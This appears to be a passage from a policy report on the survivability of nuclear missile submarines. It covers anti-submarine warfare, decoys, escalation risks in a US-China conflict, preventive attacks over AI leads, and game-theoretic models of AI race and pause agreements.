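The table shows each country's submarine warheads, as estimated by the Stockholm institute SIPRI, divided by its number of boats. The American figure excludes the two boats in overhaul, and the British figure is for the boat on patrol.

| Country | Average warheads per boat |
|---|---|
| United States | about 80 |
| France | 60 |
| Russia | 54 |
| Britain | about 40 |
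| China | 12 |

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the US stockpile at roughly 3,700 warheads, so one American missile submarine carries about 2% of it. An attacker that destroyed the other 98% could still lose dozens of cities to that submarine.

China's boats can each carry up to 12 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington. With one warhead on each missile, a boat could hit a dozen cities. But the missiles may have no warheads in peacetime. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that some American officials believe the boats on patrol carry warheads, but nobody has confirmed it. Kristensen and colleagues think it unlikely, after Xi Jinping's purge of military leaders, that the armed forces would receive warheads under normal circumstances.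 A Chinese boat that survived a surprise attack might therefore have no warheads to retaliate with, though an attacker could hardly count on this.

Pimpale argues that an attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy every boat. If five boats are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, there is a 59% chance that none escapes and a 92% chance that no more than one does. A disarming strike would therefore be much easier if the defences could stop the missiles from one surviving boat. But Pimpale estimates that stopping each missile would take 10,000 orbiting interceptors, so stopping the 12 on one Chinese boat would take 120,000, more than the whole proposed system would have. An American boat carries more than 12 missiles, so stopping them would take even more interceptors.

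### Open oceans, bastions and fleets of one

An attacker trying to disarm the United States at sea would first have to search the open Atlantic and Pacific, where Stefanick considers American missile submarines "essentially invulnerable." They are easier to find near their two home bases, in Georgia and Washington State, where an attack submarine could wait for them. Armed Navy vessels escort the missile submarines until they reach water where they can safely dive.

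British and French boats also hide in the open ocean, but each country may have only one on patrol. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying that boat has a 99% chance of destroying everything the country has at sea, and a single spy or a lucky contact might be enough to find it. In a crisis either country could send out more boats. If an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all three boats in a force of three would be 73%. An attacker might also worry about its victim's allies. At the same 90% per boat, its chance of destroying a British boat, a French boat and eight American ones at the same time would be 35%.

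The Soviet Union tried hiding its missile submarines in the open ocean but gave up. Its early missiles had such a short range that the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where American seabed microphones could detect them. Longer-range missiles let the submarines stay in bastions near home from the 1980s, but the United States followed them there with attack submarines and, according to Pimpale, also tapped Soviet naval cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". So an entire fleet of missile submarines has been vulnerable before, at least in the judgement of the navy hunting it.

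Russia's present submarines are much harder to follow. In 2021 an American general described its Severodvinsk attack submarine as "very quiet, nearly on par" with American ones, and US naval intelligence has judged Russia's newest missile submarines only slightly noisier. Arctic ice also hides them from satellites. But Finland's entry into NATO has put the alliance's territory within 200 kilometres of some of the bases that support these submarines.

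China's two bastions differ greatly in size and depth. The deep part of the South China Sea covers roughly a million square kilometres. The Bohai Gulf is a tenth of that size and on average only 18 metres deep, so a submarine 13 metres across can fully submerge in only part of it. China can rely on these waters only if its missiles have enough range. In July 2026 it fired what Kristensen and colleagues believe was an older JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres, which is not far enough to reach the continental United States from waters near China. Its submarines now carry the JL-3, which can reach part of the continental United States from either bastion, so they no longer have to pass through straits that the United States and Japan watch to get within range.

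Pimpale finds it unclear whether China or the United States could more easily attack the other's submarines. China would have to search whole oceans, but an American submarine, once found, would have no escort to drive its follower away. The United States knows roughly where China's submarines are but would have to pinpoint them among Chinese ships, aircraft and sensors.

### Why a bastion is dangerous for the hunter

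The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. In Stefanick's example, ten of them hunt five missile submarines. Even if nobody interferes, they have about a 10% chance of finding all five within 60 days and a 77% chance within 180. A similar hunt against Russia and China at once would take 20 submarines, or 40% of the 2022 force. In a war over Taiwan, the Navy would also need these submarines to sink invasion ships and protect aircraft carriers.

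The attacker's odds are better if its attack submarines follow the missile submarines from port in peacetime. James Fanell, the retired intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy should do this on every Chinese nuclear patrol. But the pursuit would have to start near a naval base, where the defender can most easily concentrate its defences.

Stefanick concludes from this that better sensors, drones and algorithms will protect missile submarines more than they threaten them. A defender near its own coast can lay sensors on the seabed and connect them to shore by cable. It can use active sonar freely because it does not need to hide. It can also place the sound source apart from the silent receivers, so an intruder hears the pulse but does not know where the receivers are. AI would probably also help the defender more than the intruder, because fixed sensors record the local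 background continuously and the defender knows where its own vessels were during the recordings.

The longer an attack submarine searches, the likelier it is to pass one of these sensors. Suppose it would need 60 days on average to find a missile submarine, while the defender's sensors would need 30 days to find it. The chance that the sensors succeed first is their rate divided by the sum of the two rates:

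(1/30) ÷ (1/30 + 1/60) = 2/3

If the defender doubles the number of sensors, its chance of detecting the hunter first rises to 80%. Across five separate hunts, the chance that every hunter finds its target first falls from 0.4% to 0.03%. These figures cover only the first detection, and the defender still has to drive the hunter off or sink it.

A hunter that has found a missile submarine is still in danger. The submarine can deliberately pass over its own side's sensors and draw any follower within their range, even if its crew doesn't know it is being followed. Cold War analysts called this "delousing". The defender knows roughly where an intruder would be, so it doesn't have to search a whole sea.

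### Tags, mines and drones

In theory, a tracking device attached to the hull would make the search unnecessary. Stefanick thinks this is very unlikely to work. Someone would have to attach the device in a guarded port or as the submarine left, and the owner could inspect the hull with underwater robots. The device would also have to send a sound or laser signal strong enough for the attacker to detect at a distance, so the owner could detect it too.

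Mines can help either side. A large mine can damage a submarine from several tens of metres away. China has many mines that it can control remotely, so it could close an approach to intruders while keeping it open for its own submarines. An attacker could also lay mines near a base, in the path of departing missile submarines, and clearing them is slow. Stefanick believes people underestimate how much mines could matter in a long war, but he expects them to favour the defender in shallow home waters, because the defender can easily replace its mines and regularly survey the seabed for new objects.

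His case against drones now looks weaker. His figure of 100,000 drones for the open ocean assumes that each would soon have to hand over to another. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, describes two Chinese drone designs, both about 40 metres long, with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres. China was testing them in the South China Sea in 2025. At 10 kilometres an hour, a drone with that range could keep going for 77 days, about as long as an average American patrol. It would not need to hand over, so an attacker might need only a few drones for each submarine.

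The range is only a claim, and a drone with a diesel engine would probably be too loud to follow a missile submarine secretly. It would also have to pick up the submarine near a guarded port and then avoid delousing, the defender's search for anything following the submarine. In a bastion, the defender's drones can recharge at stations on the seabed and do not always need to be quiet. Stefanick expects that China could keep far more drones there than the United States could for similar spending.

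### Decoys, jamming and deceived classifiers

The simplest decoy is an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. It works especially well in shallow water, which filters out some of the high frequencies that would distinguish it from a real boat at long range. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised a more elaborate decoy, an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. Its stated range of about 1,400 kilometres would cover much of a bastion, but outsiders do not know how well it works.

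Suppose five missile submarines are at sea with 20 convincing decoys. An attacker that cannot tell them apart has to follow all 25. Assigning two attack submarines to each would take 50, the entire American attack submarine force. The attacker could use AI to rule out the decoys, but if the software wrongly ruled out one real submarine in ten, the chance of destroying any one submarine would be at most 90%, and the chance of destroying all five would be at most 59%, even with perfect weapons.

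A defender could also try to mislead the enemy's classifier, which learns from labelled recordings. For example, a navy might send out decoys in peacetime for the enemy to record as real boats, or save some of its boats' quieter ways of operating for a war. Generative AI could vary a decoy's sound so that the enemy could not identify it by its repetition. Stefanick expects this to be a modest improvement, since playing a recording is already effective. However, the defender cannot test these tricks on the enemy's classifier, and the enemy may retrain the classifier after discovering them.

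Jamming drowns the signal in noise. In the earlier sonar example, an extra 10 dB of background noise would cut the detection range to about a third. The noise would also interfere with any of the defender's own passive sensors nearby, so the defender would have to choose carefully when and where to jam. Jammers can also disrupt the sound signals between drones. Chinese researchers have studied ways to overwhelm radar satellites with noise or feed them false echoes, though convincing false echoes require very precise knowledge of the satellite's position.

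### How quickly Chinese submarines are getting quieter

Public evidence about the noise of Chinese missile submarines is old and contradictory. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated the Type 094, which makes up the entire present fleet, easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. The Akulas were about as detectable as the American Los Angeles class, which dates from the 1970s. However, a Chinese source from the early 2000s claimed that the Type 094 already matched the Los Angeles class. More recent Chinese sources describe the improved Type 094A as quieter, but Horowitz reports that internal Chinese navy documents acknowledge that its crewed submarines are highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance.

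China's next generation of submarines should be harder to find. In *RADM Brookes Testimony*, a statement to a congressional commission, the US naval intelligence chief expects the Type 095 attack submarine and the Type 096 missile submarine to be substantially quieter and to enter service from the late 2020s through the 2030s (Brookes, 2026). The Type 096 is also due to carry a new missile, the JL-4, able to reach large parts of the United States from protected waters. An analyst quoted in Lokmat Times' *China's PLA threatens US underwater dominance* thinks it prudent to assume that the Type 095 will be competitive with current Western attack submarines. That judgement is based on China's progress with other warships, since nobody outside China has published measurements of the new boats.

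Russia may be speeding up this progress. *Mike Studeman Testimony* (2026) describes years of joint Chinese and Russian research on underwater robots, sensors and communications. Stefanick compares quieting submarines to building jet engines, which China struggled with for years before concentrated spending and a better-trained workforce brought results.

For now the United States keeps what Erickson (2026) calls "substantial qualitative superiority" under the sea. But Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands US submarine forces, warned that even incremental Chinese improvements could shift the balance in contested waters, according to IANS's *China closing undersea gap US warns* (2026). The sonar example suggests why, since a search for a Chinese boat would take about 40% longer if the boat became 3 dB quieter, and three times as long if it became 10 dB quieter.

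China is still building Type 094s, so its fleet will be a mixture of older and quieter designs for many years. But even a few quiet boats would make a large difference. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of four older boats and a 50% chance of destroying one new, quiet boat, its chance of destroying all five would be only 48%.

### When the home advantage stops holding

Stefanick's argument depends on the defender controlling the air and the sea surface over its bastion. In a long war, the United States might destroy radars, air defences and the shore stations that receive data from the seabed. Cables are vulnerable too. In 2021, someone cut those of Norway's undersea surveillance network. The defender would then lose many of the sensors that made searching dangerous, and American aircraft could join the search.

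If detection ranges grow, a bastion would also become unsafe sooner than the open ocean. In the example of ten hunters, two submarines take 63 days to search one region methodically with a detection range of 10 kilometres, but would take only six days with a range of 100. At that longer range, the same two submarines would still need about three and a half months to cover 10 million square kilometres of open ocean. A country whose bastion was no longer safe could send its boats out, but they would have to get past the sensors and submarines at the exits.

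Stefanick also expects sensors and data processing to improve at about the same pace on both sides. Pimpale objects that AI could give one side many years of technological progress before the other could respond. This objection is serious for Russia, which has no leading AI industry and might have to depend on Chinese help. It is less serious for China while its AI remains only months behind America's. A defender also does not need to match the attacker's technology, because loudspeakers, mines and extra patrols are fairly simple.

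To respond to a new way of detecting its submarines, a country has to know that the threat exists. Stefanick argues that a surveillance system covering an ocean would be too large to hide, which is probably true of new satellites and thousands of drones. But a better algorithm for existing sensors could remain secret. Exposing a quiet submarine in the open ocean would take a very large improvement, but a smaller one might be enough to follow a noisier submarine from its base.

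His example of five boats at sea also assumes the owner had some warning. In a surprise attack, most boats would be in port, where satellites can see them and a bastion gives little protection against missiles. Kristensen and colleagues describe China's patrols as intermittent, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls them near-continuous. Either way, China may have only one or two boats at sea on an ordinary day, and an attack submarine might already be following them. Losing all its missile submarines would not disarm China, because most of its warheads are for missiles on land, but it would disarm Britain, which has no land-based nuclear weapons.

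## How fear for the submarines could lead to nuclear escalation

A government can lose confidence in its missile submarines while they are still safe. Mendenhall writes that Soviet antisubmarine forces could do nothing against American missile submarines in 1961, but US Navy and defence officials worried seriously about a Soviet breakthrough. The Maritime Executive's *China is Preparing to Counter U.S. Submarine Surveillance System* describes a similar worry in China now, citing an article in which a Chinese naval captain and several co-authors argue that American undersea surveillance undermines China's submarine deterrent and makes the country more vulnerable to sudden attack.

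A navy may also make the opposite mistake and think its sensors are better than they are, perhaps because they worked well in exercises against its own submarines. Neither government can easily correct the other's mistake, because proving that a submarine is well hidden, or that a sensor is weak, would reveal secrets. A false belief on either side could therefore lead to nuclear escalation, even if missile submarines stay as hard to find as Stefanick expects.

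### How a worried owner might change its nuclear forces

The simplest response is to build more submarines. Zhao (2018), in *Tides of Change*, suggests that China might enlarge its fleet before it learns to make much quieter boats, so that more submarines would survive. He cites an American estimate that the US Navy needs five attack submarines to track each Chinese missile submarine at sea, allowing for travel, training and maintenance. Three Chinese boats on patrol would therefore occupy 15 of the roughly 50 American attack submarines, and each additional boat would occupy five more.

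The United States could respond by building more attack submarines. In 2016 the Navy raised its goal from 48 to 66, although Zhao could not tell how much China's missile submarines influenced that decision. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* notes that making nuclear forces harder to destroy can ease the pressure in a crisis, but that rivals tend to assume the worst about such efforts. A programme aimed at one country can also alarm another.

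To depend less on hidden submarines, a government could instead adopt launch on warning, which means firing its land-based missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive. But its leaders would have only minutes to decide, and might have to act on a warning they could not check. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose such a country has one serious false alarm every ten years, and its leaders have a 1% chance of believing it and launching. The risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake is then 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years.

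If a submarine crew needs an order from the capital before it can fire, an enemy can prevent retaliation by cutting communications. Zhao thinks China may have to choose between tight control and authorising crews in advance to launch under certain conditions. Advance authorisation would make an attack on communications less useful, but it would increase the risk of a mistaken or unauthorised launch. Logan (2016), in *China's Future SSBN Command and Control Structure*, describes this as a particular challenge for China, which has always preferred tightly centralised control of its nuclear weapons.

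### Pressure to use weapons before losing them

In a crisis, a government that doubted that its submarines would survive might feel that it had to use its nuclear weapons before an enemy destroyed them. The strength of this pressure would depend on what the government could achieve by using them. Suppose an enemy's disarming strike would mean a loss of 100, and launching everything first would bring retaliation and a loss of 95. If q is the chance that the enemy is about to strike, the expected loss from waiting is 100 × q. A full-scale launch then has the smaller expected loss only if q is above 95%.

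A single nuclear explosion, meant to frighten the enemy into stopping, might look less hopeless. If it had a 50% chance of ending the crisis without further loss and otherwise led to full-scale war, the average loss would be about 48. The government might then choose it if q exceeded 48%. A government that was sure its submarines would survive would have much less reason to do either, because it could still retaliate after an attack.

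These numbers are invented, but they suggest why the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge worries mainly about limited nuclear use. In *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (2021), she told a US congressional commission that China's arsenal was far too small for an all-out first strike on the United States. She thought that if China's leaders believed the United States was destroying their deterrent, they might use nuclear weapons against the American air bases that threatened it most. They might also explode one at sea or over an unpopulated area as a warning.

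Even precautions could make a crisis worse. If a worried owner sent all its submarines to sea and loaded them with warheads, its rival might take this as preparation for war and consider a preemptive attack. Drones could also cause confusion. Baker (2024) warns in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* that a drone near a missile submarine could malfunction or collide with it, or that the submarine's owner could misread what the drone was doing.

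In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, despite protests from the US ship operating it. According to Zhao, some Chinese analysts thought the seizure was meant to protect missile submarines. The incident caused only political and military tension, but the two countries were at peace and had time to resolve it. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

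### Posen's theory of inadvertent escalation

A conventional war could endanger missile submarines even if nobody set out to attack them. Barry Posen first made this argument in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), an article about NATO's northern flank. He developed it in the book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which describes nuclear escalation as something that naturally accompanies conventional fighting, without requiring a mindless accident or a deliberate preference for nuclear war.

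Armed forces try to win a conventional war by destroying the enemy's radars, air defences, communications and submarines. Many of these also protect the enemy's nuclear weapons or carry orders to them. According to a memo published by the Stanton Foundation, the enemy would probably judge such losses by their effect on its nuclear forces, even if the attacker had only conventional aims. It might conclude that a disarming strike had already begun and respond with nuclear weapons. The attacker's commanders might not expect this, because to them the damage to nuclear forces would be a side effect.

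China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on targets that also serve nuclear forces, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2018).

### The Maritime Strategy of 1986

The US Navy's Maritime Strategy, published in 1986, called for American attack submarines to enter Soviet bastions and deliberately attack missile submarines throughout a war, including while the fighting was still conventional. CIMSEC's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming*, an interview with the retired US admiral, explains the reasoning. Sinking the submarines would reduce the Soviet Union's reserve of nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders would see the overall balance turning against them. Supporters also argued that the threat would keep Soviet attack submarines at home to guard the bastions. McDevitt calls the plan "strategically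 dangerous".

Posen criticised the strategy at the time and explained why in a later interview with Filipoff, *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*. NATO wanted to keep any war conventional for as long as possible, but he thought sinking missile submarines would turn the conventional stage into the start of a campaign to destroy Soviet nuclear forces. He said that "no nuclear-armed country likes losing its secure second-strike capability" and that Moscow might respond by using a nuclear weapon to warn the Americans off.

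Posen also expected the Navy to press, in a crisis before any fighting, to rush attack submarines into the Barents Sea to follow the Soviet boats out of port. He worried that this could cause a war neither side wanted. He preferred to hold the submarines back and rely on barriers of sensors and forces farther south. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would keep its best attack submarines at home anyway, because American submarines could enter the bastion at any time.

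The strategy was never tested, and Posen knows of no thorough study of Soviet archives that would show whether it deterred Moscow. In peacetime the Soviet Union tolerated the trailing of its missile submarines, though Zhao notes that dangerous confrontations between the two navies continued through the 1980s. This tolerance is some evidence that a government can live with vulnerable submarines, but it does not show how Moscow would have reacted if the Americans had begun to sink them. In a 2020 article cited by Stefanick, the naval analyst Bradford Dismukes wrote that the US Navy had recently let it be known that it was considering attacks on Russian missile submarines in their bastions.

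### How a war over Taiwan could threaten China's submarines

Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, applied Posen's theory to a war between China and the United States. Her 2021 testimony describes how a conventional campaign over Taiwan could gradually look like an attack on China's nuclear forces:

1. American forces sink Chinese attack submarines because these threaten American ships. The missile submarines lose their escorts.
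2. The Americans destroy the large coastal transmitters that send orders to China's attack submarines. The missile submarines use the same transmitters, so Beijing can no longer order them to fire.
3. American aircraft and missiles attack radars, air defences and DF-26 missiles on the mainland. The DF-26 can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead.
4. Chinese leaders know little about the state of their forces, partly because the Americans are deliberately disrupting their communications. They see damage to several parts of their nuclear deterrent at once and have to decide what it means.

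Talmadge is more concerned about the combination of these losses than about any single one, which might not alarm Beijing much. Together, the losses could persuade Chinese leaders that Washington wanted to destroy their whole arsenal and perhaps overthrow them.

Zhao explains why the US Navy would find it hard to spare the missile submarines even if it wanted to. A commander who unexpectedly meets a Chinese submarine is unlikely to find out, before attacking, whether it carries nuclear missiles. China's base on Hainan serves both missile and attack submarines, as do missile submarine bases in most nuclear-armed countries. At the time of his study, the French base at Brest was the only one used solely by missile submarines.

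Some Chinese analysts have proposed putting conventional anti-ship missiles on missile submarines, though this is not government policy. American forces would then have a reason to sink the submarines in a conventional war. The Atlantic Council (2021) also warns that when a country uses a weapon capable of both nuclear and conventional roles in a conventional one, its enemy may expect a nuclear first strike.

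AI could worsen the problem by making undersea sensors more useful. If China's seabed network became good at detecting American attack submarines, the US Navy would have a stronger reason to destroy it early in a war. But China could see that as preparation for an attack on the missile submarines the network helps protect.

Talmadge's main historical evidence is the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969. On three occasions, she writes, Chinese leaders were convinced that a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. They even suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons. Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, considers the case controversial because historians have not fully explored the archives and China was just emerging from the worst of the Cultural Revolution. Leveringhaus's broader criticism is that Talmadge's argument depends heavily on what Chinese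 leaders would believe, but includes little evidence about how today's leaders interpret American intentions. That evidence is indeed missing, but without it we also can't assume that they would stay calm.

### Reasons to expect restraint

Talmadge herself describes the risk of Chinese nuclear use as "very low in absolute terms". In 2015 Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, put the odds of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China at "somewhere between nil and zero". In his reply to Talmadge, published in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he argues that the threshold for using nuclear weapons would be very high. He also disputes her scenario, in which the United States immediately launches a full-scale air and missile assault.

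Chinese experts also tend to be relaxed about the danger. The political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel spoke to 24 members of China's nuclear strategy community, and The World (2019) reported that these experts thought a conventional war with the United States was very unlikely to turn nuclear. They believed a limited nuclear war was basically impossible, because any use of nuclear weapons would quickly lead to all-out war. This belief would be a powerful reason not to use nuclear weapons first, but it could also make a government less careful about starting a conventional war, or about what it attacked during one.

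China has also lived for decades with a small, exposed nuclear arsenal, and its first missile submarine never went on patrol. Talmadge accepts that if China already regards its submarines as vulnerable, further losses might not change its behaviour much.

Its land-based forces have also grown. Zhao's 2018 figures put submarine missiles at 48% of the Chinese launchers that could potentially hit the US mainland. By 2026 submarines accounted for only about 12% of China's warheads. The two figures measure different things, but China now has many more weapons on land to rely on if it loses its submarines. *China's Sea-Based Nuclear Deterrent* (Logan, 2023) cites a Pentagon estimate that the whole arsenal would grow from fewer than 300 warheads a few years earlier to about 1,000 by 2030. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the submarines as a likely supplement to mobile missiles, which China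 can hide across its large territory.

Sinking one Chinese missile submarine would therefore be unlikely to cause a nuclear response by itself. The danger would be greater if the United States were also hitting missiles and command networks on land, as in Talmadge's scenario.

### How fear of AI and fear for submarines could combine

A government might attack a rival's AI programme because it expected the AI to expose its own submarines. In the earlier bargaining example, a nuclear deterrent that guaranteed a third of the stakes made waiting worth 0.4, while war was worth 0.2. Let x be the chance that the rival's AI will make the deterrent worthless. Waiting is then worth 0.4 − 0.3x, so war is the better choice if x is above two thirds.

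The government would also have a reason to act early, while its submarines can still retaliate and the rival has to be careful about hitting back. If the government waited for proof that the submarines were exposed, it would already have lost that protection. A promise from the rival not to hunt them would not help much, because the rival could later break it (the commitment problem).

The rival might be tempted to attack for a different reason. A war between nuclear powers normally costs far too much to be worthwhile, but a state that could find and destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons might expect a much cheaper one. Suppose that such a state is in the position of the declining state in the original example. It has an even chance of winning now, and waiting is worth only 0.1. War costs 0.3 if its disarming strike succeeds and 10 if the strike fails. With s as the chance of success, attacking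 is better than waiting when

0.5 − 0.3s − 10(1 − s) > 0.1

This is true only if s is more than about 99%. The threshold depends on how bad a failed strike would be:

| Cost of war after a failed strike | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (as much as everything at stake) | 86% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

The strike has to destroy every weapon that could retaliate, including those on land. For five submarines alone, the attacker would need a 99.8% chance of destroying each one.

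The attacker's confidence in its own deterrent matters just as much. If that deterrent guaranteed it a third of the stakes, waiting would be worth 0.4, while even an attack that was certain to succeed would be worth only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so it would have no reason to attack. A state is most tempted to attack when it thinks it can find its rival's weapons today and fears that the rival's AI will soon neutralise its own.

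These results assume that disarming the rival does not improve the attacker's chance of winning. If it guaranteed victory, the required chance of success would fall but remain very high, at about 94%, or 97% for a state that trusted its own deterrent.

### When an AI system is too sure

A navy could not establish a 99% chance of success by practising, but an AI system might produce such a figure anyway. Suppose it gives a disarming strike a 99.5% chance of success. If that is right, attacking is worth about 0.15 in the example, slightly more than the 0.1 from waiting. But the system may have missed something important, such as a submarine in an underground base or a decoy it always mistakes for a real submarine. Suppose the chance of success would be only 50% in that case. Then a probability of just over 1% that the system has made such a mistake is enough to make attacking worse than waiting.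 If that probability is 5%, the overall chance of success is 97% and attacking is worth about −0.09.

An attacker would probably wait until it believed it had found every submarine, which makes false confidence more likely. In an earlier example, a navy was in contact with all five enemy submarines only 0.4% of the time. Suppose its leaders ask an AI system every day whether the navy has found all five. The system always answers yes when the navy has, but also answers yes on 1% of the other days. Only 29% of its yes answers are then correct. For 99% of them to be correct, the system could wrongly answer yes no more than about once in 67 years.

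Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders may rely too much on AI judgements in a crisis, when they are short of time and overwhelmed by AI-generated information. An enemy might have deceived the system or secretly hacked the forces the system was assessing. Rendall and colleagues also acknowledge that AI could lead to more rational decisions. A system that accurately reported its uncertainty would usually advise against a disarming strike, but leaders who had asked for a number might give the caveats little attention.

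### Could better sensing calm a crisis?

Better sensors might reassure a country that nobody is following its submarines. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that an enemy is trailing one of them. The submarine crosses a line of friendly sensors that would detect a follower 80% of the time and give a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. If the sensors detect nothing, which would happen 69% of the time, the estimated chance of a follower falls to about 9%. If they raise an alarm, the estimate rises to 77%, so almost a quarter of alarms would be false.

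Such information would be useful even if it showed that a submarine was being followed, because the owner could send ships to drive the follower away before a crisis got worse. Logan expects a credible Chinese submarine force to reduce the pressure on Beijing to use its weapons before losing them. He adds that such a force could make China less afraid of American nuclear threats, and so more willing to risk a conventional war.

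AI could also help an American commander recognise a Chinese missile submarine and leave it alone. But the same software would help a commander with orders to sink it, and Beijing could not tell which orders the commander had.

Sensors near China's coast would reassure Beijing only while they were working. If American forces cut the sensors' cables at the start of a war, Chinese leaders would stop receiving evidence that their submarines were safe. They would then have to guess whether the Americans had cut the cables to protect their own attack submarines or to begin hunting China's missile submarines.

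## What could lower the risk

A government is likely to attack a rival's AI programme only if the rival is pulling ahead, seems likely to exploit its lead, and seems possible to stop without unacceptable losses. Agreements to slow AI development would reduce the lead. Promises of restraint would address fears about how the leading country would use it, while defences and threats of retaliation would make an attack less attractive. At sea, governments could make missile submarines harder to find, depend on them less, or agree not to hunt them.

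### When both sides would agree to slow down

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries that each choose either to develop AGI carefully or to race. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B, which is smaller. If only one of them races, the careful country still has a chance x of coming first, but x is less than half. Racing by either country imposes an expected cost c on both, because it makes a catastrophe more likely. Racing is the better choice, whatever the other country does, if

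(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating one that races. The left side is then 0.3 × 60 = 18. The table shows each country's expected payoff for a cost below 18 and a cost above it.

| Choices | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 70 | 70 |
| This country races, the other is careful | 78 | 58 |
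| This country is careful, the other races | 42 | 22 |
| Both race | 60 | 40 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is set at 10, each country does better by racing, although both would prefer that neither did. If it is set at 30, a country does better by being careful when it trusts its rival to be careful, but still does better by racing when it expects its rival to race. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one.

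In another version of the model, both countries earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives at an unpredictable time. Even with a cost of 10, an agreement can hold if careful development earns enough before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each period, careful development must earn about 0.9 more per period than racing alone would. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 8 more per period. An agreement that was stable while AGI looked distant could therefore collapse as AGI came closer.

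*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It finds that a moratorium can be in both countries' interests if their leaders consider losing control of AI much worse than losing to the rival. A moratorium is hardest to achieve when the two countries are nearly level, because a little corner-cutting could decide the race. If one country is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, but the other may keep racing in the hope of overtaking it. In Root's simplest model, which leaves out shared catastrophic risks, the two countries end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

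### How long a pause could last

A country that pauses needs enough time to respond if its rival cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how this time might shrink. In its example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that started cheating a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.7 months.

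Monitoring can discourage cheating without catching every cheat. In Gan's model, cooperation is worth 2.5, undetected cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0, and cheating that is discovered in time leads to an open race. With a 32% chance of discovery, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as cooperation. But as the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the chance of discovery at 32%. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

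These payoffs are invented, and few governments would be comfortable with a system in which 68% of attempts to cheat succeeded. But the shrinking response time is a more general problem. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China begin a five-year pause in 2035, which is far longer than any of these limits. Freezing the number of chips as well would remove the cause of the problem in Gan's model, but it would be expensive for everyone who uses AI.

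### Why compliance is hard to check

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's aircraft or tanks. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is different because its civilian and military uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. The same software might plan deliveries for a retailer or an army. To find out how a country was using such software, inspectors might need to see the algorithms, the training data and the systems that depended on them, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe place such technologies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than governments could accept.

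Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to carry digital watermarks or run on special chips. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. The American chemical industry had a similar reason to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, since exclusion could have cost it $600 million a year. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel could work only if cheating brought a limited, short-lived advantage. Governments that believed this would already have little reason to launch a preventive attack.

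Limits on computing power may be easier to check, because inspectors would not have to tell civilian from military uses. Under Plan A, each country would declare its chips, and large training runs would happen only in data centres that inspectors had audited. Better algorithms could still let a developer achieve more with a few hidden chips, so an agreement might have to restrict research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions. It adds that governments may want to ban research that would undermine inspections, such as work on training a model across many scattered sites.

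### Making a leader's promises believable

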